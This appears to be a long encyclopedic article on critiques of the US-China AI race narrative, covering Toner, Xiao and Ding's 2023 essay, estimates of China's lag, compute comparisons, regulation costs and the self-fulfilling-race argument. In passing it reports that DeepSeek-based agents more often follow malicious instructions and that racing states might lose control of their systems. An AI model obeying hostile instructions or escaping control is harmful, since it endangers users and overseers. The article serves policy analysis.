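# Critiques of the US-China AI race narrative by Helen Toner and others

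## The 2023 essay and the claim it answered

The US-China AI race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach advanced artificial intelligence first, and that the winner will gain a lasting advantage. American politicians, officials and technology executives have repeated it since about 2017, often adding that rules that slow American companies would let China take the lead. Several researchers reject one or both of these claims. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding gave one of the clearest early statements of this view in a June 2023 essay in *Foreign Affairs*. They argued that Chinese AI was years behind American AI and more tightly regulated, so fear of China gave Congress no reason to leave the American industry unregulated.

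The three opened their essay by citing people they disagreed with. In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told a Senate hearing that one "peril" of regulation was slowing American industry until "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, said the same month that the United States was in "a relatively precarious position" and had to move fastest. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had said in 2021 that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation." Fortune (2023) reported that in April 2023 Schmidt used the same reasoning to oppose a proposed six-month pause in developing complex AI systems, saying the pause would "simply benefit China".

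Altman's position was more complicated than the quotation suggests. At the same hearing, he proposed that the government license the most powerful systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He suggested basing the threshold on computing power or, preferably, on dangerous abilities such as helping to create novel biological agents. By May 2025 he was asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", Fortune (2025) reported.

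Much of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text, such as the models behind ChatGPT. An LLM's parameters are the numbers that determine how it processes information. Training adjusts them using text, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, needed to train and run a model. US export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Many people who speak of a race have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, but the 2023 essay is about the chatbots of its day and the models behind them.

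### Origins, and an earlier reply

The narrative took shape in American reactions to a national plan, published by China's government in July 2017, that made AI a strategic priority. Many Western observers assumed from the plan that China was already a leader, Ding recalled in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China*, a June 2023 interview with the magazine *Asterisk*. Prominent people spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 persuaded Americans that they were falling behind. Schmidt predicted in 2017 that China would catch up by 2020, pull ahead by 2025 and "dominate the industries of AI" by 2030. Before 2016 a Google search for "AI arms race" produced fewer than 300 results; in November 2018 Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding found more than 50,000, as they reported in *Beyond The AI Arms Race*. A year later the presidential candidate Andrew Yang said in a televised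 debate that America was potentially losing that race, and Pascal and Hwang (2019) quoted him in arguing for a mix of competition and cooperation. In a 2020 essay for the Belfer Center, Schmidt and Graham Allison called it a race the United States "can and must win". Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose final report in March 2021 recommended $40 billion of spending as a "modest down payment", according to Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* (2023). In January 2025 Senator Chuck Schumer applied the Sputnik comparison to a model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek, as Liu and Widder (2026) recount in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*.

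Ding and Toner had been arguing against this view for years before the 2023 essay. Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI in a weekly newsletter, ChinAI. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, or CSET, and in 2023 also sat on OpenAI's board, so she was publicly disagreeing with the chief executive of a company she helped oversee. Xiao was in Columbia University's political science department.

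The 2018 piece, which Toner and Ding wrote with Remco Zwetsloot, reviews *AI Superpowers* by Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's operations in China. Lee expected China to match or overtake the United States. He thought that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, and that data now mattered more than elite researchers. In his view, both changes favoured China, which had hungry entrepreneurs and more internet users than America and Europe combined.

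Zwetsloot and colleagues disputed each point. They argued that deep learning, the method behind recent progress, had advanced through many small and medium-sized innovations that were still coming, so laboratories doing basic research would keep their edge. OpenAI announced GPT-3, from which ChatGPT descends, eighteen months later. They also argued that data is mostly useful for questions about the subject it covers, so records of Chinese shoppers help predict Chinese shopping but do little to change the military balance. Finally, they doubted Lee's account of state planning. China's $150 billion semiconductor fund, which analysts had cited as a decisive asset, had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung alone spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017.

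In 2018 they worried about the race itself. They wanted the United States to fund research and act against illicit technology transfer, but feared that a Cold War mindset would push governments into deploying accident-prone weapons too early or spreading dangerous capabilities by mistake. Ding told Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, that misinformation about China could lead Washington into misguided policy. The 2023 essay addresses one such policy, the decision not to regulate.

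### The argument of June 2023

Toner, Xiao and Ding first argued that China's models trailed America's by "years, not months". Chinese researchers had told them that Chinese LLMs were at least two or three years behind the best American ones.

They thought reports to the contrary were mostly hype, and they gave two examples. The first was WuDao 2.0, which the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-sponsored laboratory, released in the summer of 2021. It had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, and *Forbes* called it "bigger, stronger, faster AI". But extra parameters help little unless data and compute grow with them, and the count was inflated because WuDao 2.0 was a series of models rather than one. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, April 2023) lists a language model, an image generator and two systems that handle both text and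 images among its parts. Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly described the whole. The second example was Ernie Bot, which the search company Baidu offered as China's answer to ChatGPT. Baidu showed only prerecorded examples at the launch, and people who later tried the chatbot found that it struggled with basic arithmetic and translation.

Chinese laboratories advanced largely by reproducing and adjusting research from abroad, the three wrote, like a slower cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream. If the leaders slowed down, the Chinese laboratories probably would too. This answers the race narrative more directly than the lag does, because it implies that rules that slowed American research would also slow Chinese research. But the comparison also suggests that Chinese laboratories could stay close behind for a long time with less effort.

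The 2023 essay cited a literature review as evidence of the pressure to keep up. In August 2021, more than 100 Stanford researchers had published a long paper on "foundation models", a category that includes LLMs. BAAI answered seven months later with a 200-page survey by nearly 100 co-authors, and within weeks a Google researcher discovered that large sections came from other people's papers. Journalists suspected that senior researchers had given graduate students as little as a week to write a section. The affair embarrassed BAAI, but it is weak evidence about whether Chinese engineers could build a good model.

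Chips were a firmer constraint. China's semiconductor industry was several generations behind the leading edge. Of the 26 models that Ding and Xiao had studied, 17 used chips from the American company Nvidia and three used Chinese ones; their table and text identify no chip maker for the other six. Chinese groups could still legally rent the best American chips through cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, but the authors expected that tightening US restrictions would worry Beijing.

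Censorship and regulation also constrained Chinese developers. LLMs are hard to censor because they can produce text on any topic a user raises. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that Chinese models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine would recall the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Developers had only crude tools for keeping a model off a topic, so a company that feared punishment had to block a great deal and accept a less useful product. Rules in force since January 2023 required providers to "dispel rumors" that users spread with their products. Draft rules from April would have required developers to verify the truth and accuracy of a model's output and training data, a severe demand in a field that trains on text from all over the web.

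In the *Asterisk* interview, Ding himself predicted that the government would soften the April draft's training-data provisions, as it did that July. He thought the duty to control politically sensitive content would stay, but that companies might avoid it by selling to businesses instead of the public. The argument from Chinese regulation is therefore stronger when it relies on censorship than when it relies on the April draft.

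The three granted that a crackdown would harm the United States if it crippled American AI while unrestricted Chinese companies flourished. But they doubted that well-designed rules would slow American innovation, and argued that even if they did, China was not about to surge ahead. They also acknowledged that Chinese AI "may yet turn a corner".

Toner, Xiao and Ding accepted much of the race narrative. They argued that the American lead was not in danger, but did not deny that there was a contest or that the lead mattered. Their case therefore depends on facts that can change. They also never estimated how many months a given rule would delay American developers, and without that estimate nobody can say how large a lead is enough.

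They cited the Cold War as a precedent, when inflated estimates of Soviet strength led American officials to base policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" that did not exist. They also recalled Mark Zuckerberg's warning to Congress, five years earlier, that breaking up Facebook would only strengthen its Chinese counterparts. AI companies, by contrast, were asking for rules. They wrote that if America risked falling behind anywhere, it was in regulation, where China had already acted and the European Union was close to passing its AI Act. The US government had drafted principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and in a risk management framework from its standards institute. The three asked Congress to pass legislation making the main principles enforceable. They left open which agency should hold the power, what outside auditors should do, how much companies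 should disclose and who should pay when something goes wrong.

### How large was the lag?

The April study, which Ding and Xiao wrote, gives a milder verdict than the essay they co-wrote. They collected 26 large models that Chinese laboratories released between 2020 and 2022, read the papers and the Chinese online discussion, and interviewed researchers at leading laboratories. They judged that the best Chinese models were "not far behind" the state of the art in the West.

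Ding and Xiao compared models by size and by performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests. On size, Chinese developers had released a model larger than GPT-3 within a year of its announcement. The essay rejects size as a measure in the case of WuDao 2.0, and Ding and Xiao themselves noted that later research had weakened it. On benchmarks, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 had set a record on SuperGLUE, an English-language test, and a model from Microsoft's Asian research arm and Peking University had led on eight image and video tasks. The benchmark results are stronger evidence, though many of the 26 models were trained only on Chinese data and evaluated only on Chinese tests.

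Ding gave *Asterisk* another estimate in the same month as the essay, saying that Chinese laboratories had taken about one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on benchmarks.

The two figures differ partly because they have different starting points. Ding's is based on when China equalled GPT-3, a model from May 2020, while the essay's concerns the frontier in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT. By then American developers had added reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and further training steers it towards the kind they prefer. Ding found no use of this method in any of the 26 models, though he allowed that he might have missed examples because the sample stopped in 2022. OpenAI had used it in InstructGPT, the step between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. A laboratory could therefore equal GPT-3 on paper and still have nothing like ChatGPT, which is consistent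 with the poor reviews of Ernie Bot.

He also argued that the best Chinese laboratories kept following because they had to meet revenue goals and committed money only after someone else had shown that an approach worked. OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could in his view spend years on ideas with no commercial target.

The two publications also use different kinds of evidence. Anyone can check a benchmark score, but developers choose which scores to report. Researchers' private opinions may reflect what the scores don't measure, but Toner, Xiao and Ding did not report how many people they had asked or what those people were comparing. One and a half to two years is the best-supported of the three estimates because it links an American model to Chinese ones, all with known dates. "Years, not months" was the boldest reading of the evidence. The difference matters for policy because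 a lead of eighteen months leaves much less room for costly regulation than a lead of three years.

### PanGu-α and the shortage of compute

The essay cited PanGu-α, a model that Huawei and several partners announced in April 2021, as evidence that Chinese developers lacked compute. PanGu-α ran on 2,048 of Huawei's own Ascend chips and, according to the essay, seemed to have used far less compute than best practice would recommend. In their April 2023 study, Ding and Xiao report that the team stopped training the 207-billion-parameter model after 40 billion tokens, for a total of 796 petaFLOP/s-days, compared with 3,650 for GPT-3. (One petaFLOP/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations a second for a day.)

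The standard of best practice comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget must choose between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find the best split and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, or about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a broad exam-style benchmark, compared with 60 per cent for Gopher.

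By this rule, a model of PanGu-α's size needs about 4.1 trillion tokens. Forty billion tokens is one per cent of that, or one token for every five parameters.

GPT-3 also fell short of Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, reports 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Under the rule, a model that size should have had 3.7 trillion tokens. The rule was also published eleven months after PanGu-α, too late for Huawei to follow. (Developers now often exceed it on purpose, because a small model with long training is cheap to run; *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of LLaMA-3 8B, at roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.) A fairer standard for 2021 is the usual practice at the time, about 300 billion tokens regardless of model size. By Ding and Xiao's count, PanGu-α had less than a seventh of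 that.

The April study's token count for PanGu-α is open to doubt. The developers' own report, *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), gives a training schedule of 130,000 steps with 2,048 text sequences each, then 130,000 steps with 1,024, where every sequence is 1,024 tokens long. That comes to about 409 billion tokens, ten times the April study's figure. The table applies the 6 × N × D formula to both token counts for PanGu-α and to three other models. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives the size and token count of the model of the same name, built by the Chinese company Inspur.

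| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (petaFLOP/s-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3,650 |
| PanGu-α, token count from Ding and Xiao | 207 | 40 | 0.2 | 575 |
| PanGu-α, schedule in Zeng and colleagues | 207 | 409 | 2.0 | 5,880 |
| Yuan 1.0 | 246 | 180 | 0.7 | 3,070 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 | 6,810 |

If Huawei's team completed the schedule, PanGu-α used more compute than GPT-3 and the example fails. But the schedule may have been only a plan. The April study's total of 796 petaFLOP/s-days fits the lower count much better, but both figures come from that study, so they don't independently confirm each other. Zeng and colleagues say they moved half of their chips to other experiments midway through training, which on the printed schedule was after about 270 billion tokens. They call their models "still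 under-trained", which would be true by Chinchilla's standard whether or not they completed the schedule.

Other Chinese models are more reliable evidence of the compute available in China. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days and cut the run to 35, which supports the essay. But the April study's first finding on compute is that some Chinese models had matched GPT-3. Inspur reported 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days for Yuan 1.0 in October 2021. That is a third more than the formula gives, perhaps because its engineers repeated part of the calculation to save memory. Baidu's figures for ERNIE 3.0 Titan in December 2021 come to about 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days. The two companies published these figures 17 and 19 months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, which is close to the lag Ding described in *Asterisk* and shorter than the one in the essay.

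## The case for racing and the critics' replies

The 2023 essay accepted that America and China were competing and argued that America was in no danger of losing. The wider dispute is about whether the competition is a race at all, and what a country should give up to win one. The case for racing has four premises:

1. Advanced AI brings decisive power, and the country that gets it first keeps it.
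2. A Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one.
3. Regulation costs more of the American lead than it is worth.
4. The rivalry is a fact, so dropping the word "race" would change nothing.

Some people who fear a Chinese lead don't accept all four. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has argued since 2024 that China must not get advanced AI first. In 2026 he also proposed laws that would slow his own company down.

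### Decisive power and the finish line

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military argument for racing in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI that can do AI research to improve itself quickly into superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Its owner would have billions of automated scientists and engineers, and could make a century of military progress in under a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition barely matched Iraq in troops and tanks, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000.

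Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Strategists call such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, one so large that its holder could dominate all rivals for good.

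Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), made a more guarded version of the argument. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. If China could get the chips, both countries would have such systems, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and capital into military uses. If it couldn't, only America and its allies would have them, at least for a while. He saw "at least the possibility" that AI's help in building better AI would make that lead last.

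In September 2025, Toner, then CSET's interim executive director, told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that she was "perfectly happy to say that we're competing with China on AI". But she said a race is different because it has a finish line and coming second is worth nothing. AI might have a finish line if the first country to build self-improving AI could compound its advantage until nobody could catch up. She didn't think it was at all clear that this would happen. If systems instead improve steadily and spread through many uses, being slightly ahead on a given day matters little, and treating the contest as winner-take-all is risky.

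The size of a lead in AI depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one of them twelve months behind. If AI capability doubles every six months, the leader's AI is always four times as capable as the follower's. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, the same twelve months make it 4,096 times as capable. But the follower still reaches every milestone a year later, so the lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses that year to stop the follower from reaching them.

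Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that to stop China, America would have to conquer it, destroy its capacity for AI research and keep watch indefinitely, or threaten it with annihilation. The two law professors think politicians who want this should say so openly. They also doubt that any lead would last long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and said little about its methods. Competitors could now see that the approach worked, and four months later DeepSeek released R1, which used it too. Arbel and Tokson admit that leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, but those depend on factories and on know-how that is hard to write down. They expect diminishing returns from AI self-improvement, with hardware and electricity as the final bottlenecks.

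The o1 case is good evidence about products sold to the public, but weaker evidence about a system that a laboratory keeps to itself and uses for research, which is the case that matters most for Aschenbrenner. Toner's exception has also become more pressing since her interview. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but think the early stages of self-improvement may already be visible.

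Aschenbrenner's further claim that superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence is still a forecast. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that nuclear powers could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome.

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, raises a different objection in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), which divides the competition into several contests: the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, worldwide influence over technologies and standards, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in the others. He thinks the most plausible outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", with each country ahead in different areas. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025),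 he said China was "most poised to completely eat our lunch" in physical uses of AI.

Kahl's argument works well if AI develops like other industries. It doesn't refute Aschenbrenner's, since a superintelligence would presumably design better robots too. But even some advocates of an American lead reject the idea of a finish line. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that asks for tighter chip controls, warns that the word "race" can give the false impression of a point after which one side has conclusively won. Anthropic wants an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

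### Why a Chinese lead might be worse

Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who may refuse orders. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would remove this limit and could make a dictatorship permanent, because robots would do the policing and AI would check every citizen for dissent. He says he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants a system that can correct its mistakes. Amodei shares this fear. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called China the country most likely to overtake America in AI and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me."

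In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026), a former State Department adviser now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gives the argument more institutional detail, starting with Chinese law. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges every organisation and citizen to support the intelligence services, and a policy called military-civil fusion is meant to let the army benefit from commercial research. Remler concludes that no Chinese company can refuse a request from the Communist Party. The dangers he lists include cyberattacks, better weapons, censorship, espionage and foreign dependence on Chinese technology. Some of these could spread without any order from Beijing, because Chinese companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He reports that software agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than those built on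 American models to follow malicious instructions.

The evidence for repression inside China is strong, but the premise also requires that a lead in AI would let Beijing dominate other countries, and that Beijing would choose to. The proponents do not fully support these two claims with evidence. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Party's intentions, and argues from its record and from the history of dictatorships. Remler's figure on malicious instructions shows that safeguards are weak, which would be dangerous under any government.

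The premise also compares the two countries, and its proponents say less about the American side. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone who held such power would find it terribly tempting to use, and he hopes that the American constitutional tradition would restrain the country's leaders. In the essay that Axios quoted, Amodei ranked AI companies as the next danger after authoritarian governments. It is reasonable to prefer that a country with elections and independent courts lead, but that preference does not establish how much risk the country should take to stay ahead.

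American policy has not followed the premise consistently either. In her interview with Wiblin, Toner discussed American deals, which she understood were still provisional, for large data centres with Nvidia chips in Gulf countries. She noted that one of these countries, the United Arab Emirates, scores about 18 out of 100 on Freedom House's democracy index. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, defended chip exports to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia as necessary "to win the AI race", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. If the danger is that autocrats will have powerful AI, such deals could increase it.

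Remler himself rejects the race framing. A Chinese system that can carry out a cyberattack on its own threatens Americans whether or not they have a better one. He also thinks rankings make Washington complacent when its lead grows and defeatist when its lead shrinks. His six recommendations are mostly about testing Chinese models, issuing warnings and sharing information with allies, and none requires American laboratories to move faster.

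### What regulation costs

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", proposed removing regulatory barriers. Six months earlier Trump had revoked a Biden order that required AI companies to report basic safety information. Sacks said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models, ran a website claiming that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for the site. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose behaviour does not fully match what people want.

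None of these statements includes an estimate of how much a rule would delay developers. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of regulation in late 2025, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The main bills at the time would have required large developers to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test models for catastrophic abilities and report the results. Two nonprofits that do similar testing, METR and Apollo Research, spend perhaps $5 million and $15 million a year, so Alexander allowed $25 million for a company. He expected OpenAI to spend at least $25 billion on training GPT-6, so testing would equal 0.1 per cent of the training cost. People at AI laboratories told him to multiply by ten for staff time, complexity and delay, which raised the figure to 1 per cent. He added another 1 per cent for the rules that campaigners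 might ask for next, for a total of 2 per cent.

Alexander assumed that America had ten times as much compute as China, and that this gave it a lead of one to two years. At that rate, each tenfold change in the ratio changes the lead by one to two years, and smaller changes count in proportion to their logarithm. The table applies this to his 2 per cent, his worst cases, and his figure for the scenario in which America sold advanced chips to China.

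| Change | American compute relative to Chinese | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules that add 2% to training costs | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| A rule that adds 10% | 9.1 times | 15 to 30 days |
| Ten such rules, adding 100% in total | 5 times | 4 to 7 months |
| Selling advanced chips to China | about 2 times | 8 to 17 months |

In Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, Rohit Krishnan agrees with most of Alexander's points but rejects his conclusion. His main objection is that the direct cost of compliance is a poor measure of how much it slows an organisation. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but he thinks it slows the business by far more than that. Rules also tend to accumulate, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of September 2001. He also thinks it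 is unsafe to assume that China will remain content to follow, because its government can redirect capital very quickly.

Krishnan's answer depends on how one expects AI to develop. If AI improves itself and China is close behind, every month counts and rules that cause delay could be disastrous. If progress is gradual, the concern is whether rules slow down the businesses that use AI. Alexander largely agrees on this last point. He thinks China is most likely to win in applications, so he criticises Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires schools, hospitals and firms that use AI in decisions to assess it every year for discrimination.

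Krishnan is right that delay matters more than money, and Alexander's allowance for delay comes from informal conversations. But Krishnan's Facebook example is also an impression, since he does not measure the drag. According to the table, safety rules would have to double the cost of training to set America back even four months, and that increase is fifty times what Alexander estimates. A rule that made companies wait for permission could delay them more directly, but none of the current proposals on Alexander's list included one.

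In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) goes further and argues that good regulation often helps innovation. As he notes, though, much of the research on this question concerns environmental rules, and findings about cleaner cars apply only loosely to AI.

According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Toner said that America was not on track to prevent China from stealing its most advanced models, so a lead won by speed could quickly disappear. Aschenbrenner also warned in 2024 that infiltrating American laboratories was "essentially" trivial for China, and that China could use a stolen model to start its own intelligence explosion. Krishnan replies that laboratories already guard their models carefully and that Chinese progress does not seem to depend on theft. But a self-improving system would be worth far more to a thief than any model so far. California's SB 53, one of the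 laws Alexander discusses, requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models, and a rule like that could help preserve the American lead.

### Can the story create the race?

Defenders of the race narrative can reply that critics are merely arguing about the word "race". Anthropic points out that both governments describe themselves as competing. Aschenbrenner argues that no treaty would hold, because any government that feared superintelligence would also see that falling months behind might be permanent, so each side would be tempted to break the agreement first. His main hope is a lead long enough for America to pause at a critical moment and make its systems safe. It could stop for six months if it were two years ahead, but not if it were two months ahead.

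The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh does not deny the rivalry, but he calls the more specific story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" and warns that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Arbel and Tokson explain how, using the security dilemma, a concept from international relations. One country speeds up to protect itself, the other sees this as a threat and speeds up too, and the first country then has evidence that it was right to worry. This can happen even if the advantage is not real. Rendall and colleagues argue that even an unfounded fear of a disabling first strike could make governments quicker to use force in a crisis. They also warn that both countries might skimp on safety and lose control of the systems they were racing to build.

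Some of this is supported by evidence as well as theory. Hegseth explicitly put speed ahead of caution. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

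But that is one remark at one meeting, and the central claim, that American talk of a race makes Beijing spend more or take more risks, is an inference from how rivals have behaved in the past. Toner's account to 80,000 Hours gives some reason to doubt that the effect is large. She said that by 2015 at the latest, China assumed that America would try to cut off its access to technology and that it needed its own. When Washington did restrict China's access to chips, China's initial response was "not very retaliatory". American laboratories also have reason to hurry because they are competing with one another, not only with China.

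Both sides agree that a close race is dangerous. Anthropic says it would push companies to release models with less testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic want to avoid a close race by widening the American lead, while their critics want to reduce the pressure to race. But China may see a growing American lead as a threat it must answer, and American restraint would achieve little if China is determined to race anyway.

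### Who uses the narrative, and for what

The journalist Yi-Ling Liu and three co-authors, including Ó hÉigeartaigh, traced how technology companies have used the narrative. Liu summarised their findings in a 2026 Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Palantir and Scale AI both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI because of China, and both won contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 submission on the Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in arguments for looser copyright rules on training data.

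These findings are a good reason to check what the companies say about China, but they do not show that it is false, because a company can profit from a true claim. Judging claims by who funds them would also give odd results, because the same foundation, Coefficient Giving, is the main funder of Transformer, which published Liu's criticism of the race narrative, and also supported Remler's report on the dangers of Chinese AI.

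More tellingly, the same goal supports opposite policies on chips. Amodei wants to stop China from buying advanced chips, because for him winning means building the most powerful systems first. David Sacks would rather have Chinese AI run on American chips, because for him winning means that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Toner told 80,000 Hours that this amounts to saying America is winning as long as it is selling chips to China. By Alexander's figures, selling the chips would reduce America's lead far more than the safety rules Sacks opposes would.

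The companies' position has shifted too. In 2023 Toner, Xiao and Ding pointed out that AI firms were asking for regulation. In August 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". In July 2026 employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which said that society might need "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

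Amodei called for a slowdown that September, with support from Altman. In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. He opposed a general pause. Axios reported in December 2026 that Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they regulate.

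Alexander's estimate leaves out regulations that directly cause delays, as Amodei's proposal would. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated the American lead to be "at least several months". A single wait of 60 to 90 days could use up a large part of that, and a wait before every new generation could use up all of it if Chinese laboratories kept going at full speed. Those laboratories might slow down too if they still depend on American advances, as the 2023 essay claimed. Amodei's support for chip controls fits this plan, since a longer lead would give America more time to wait.

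## How far Chinese AI trails American AI

When Toner, Xiao and Ding wrote that Chinese models were at least two or three years behind, the best American model was OpenAI's GPT-4, released less than three months earlier. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after its release. That lag is much shorter than the essay implied, and a little shorter than the year and a half to two years that Ding had given for GPT-3.

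The essay's figure could also mean that Chinese models of June 2023 resembled American models of 2020 or 2021. Epoch's data begin in January 2023, so they can't show whether that is true. But if China started two or three years behind and reached the American level in 14 months, it was catching up fast.

### Why the measurements disagree

The gap is usually measured by how long after an American model's release a Chinese model reaches the same score. Even with exact dates, the gap can be counted in two ways. OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini in September 2024 and the full o1 on 17 December. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale combining many benchmarks, o1-mini scores 136.6, R1 139.3 and o1 142.7. R1 came a little over four months after o1-mini, which it outscored, but an American model had been ahead of it for only five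 weeks. Epoch counts from the release of the American model that the Chinese one has matched, which makes the gap four months, the shortest in its record.

The lag between public releases also cannot show how far ahead the leading laboratories are internally, because laboratories can hold back models. OpenAI announced its next reasoning model, o3, on 20 December 2024, a month before R1 appeared, but did not release it until April 2025. When Epoch's series ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3. By then, customers had had access to o3 for eight months, and OpenAI had had it for about a year. Chinese laboratories may hold models back too.

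News reports often give the difference in scores on a single date instead. In April 2026 Stanford's AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7 per cent behind the best American one, Caixin Global (2026) reported. The same month the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it about eight months behind. Both figures can be right, because when the best models answer nearly every question on a test, their scores bunch together even if months of progress separate them.

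How many months a gap in points represents depends on how fast the leading models are improving. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months. Epoch had measured the frontier's pace after September 2024 at 14 points a year. At that pace, eight points would take seven months, so the leading models must have improved faster in early 2026, or in larger jumps.

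The gap can also be measured in compute, which limits what a country can train next and how many people it can serve, and in adoption, which determines what its economy gets from the models it already has.

### The estimates in order

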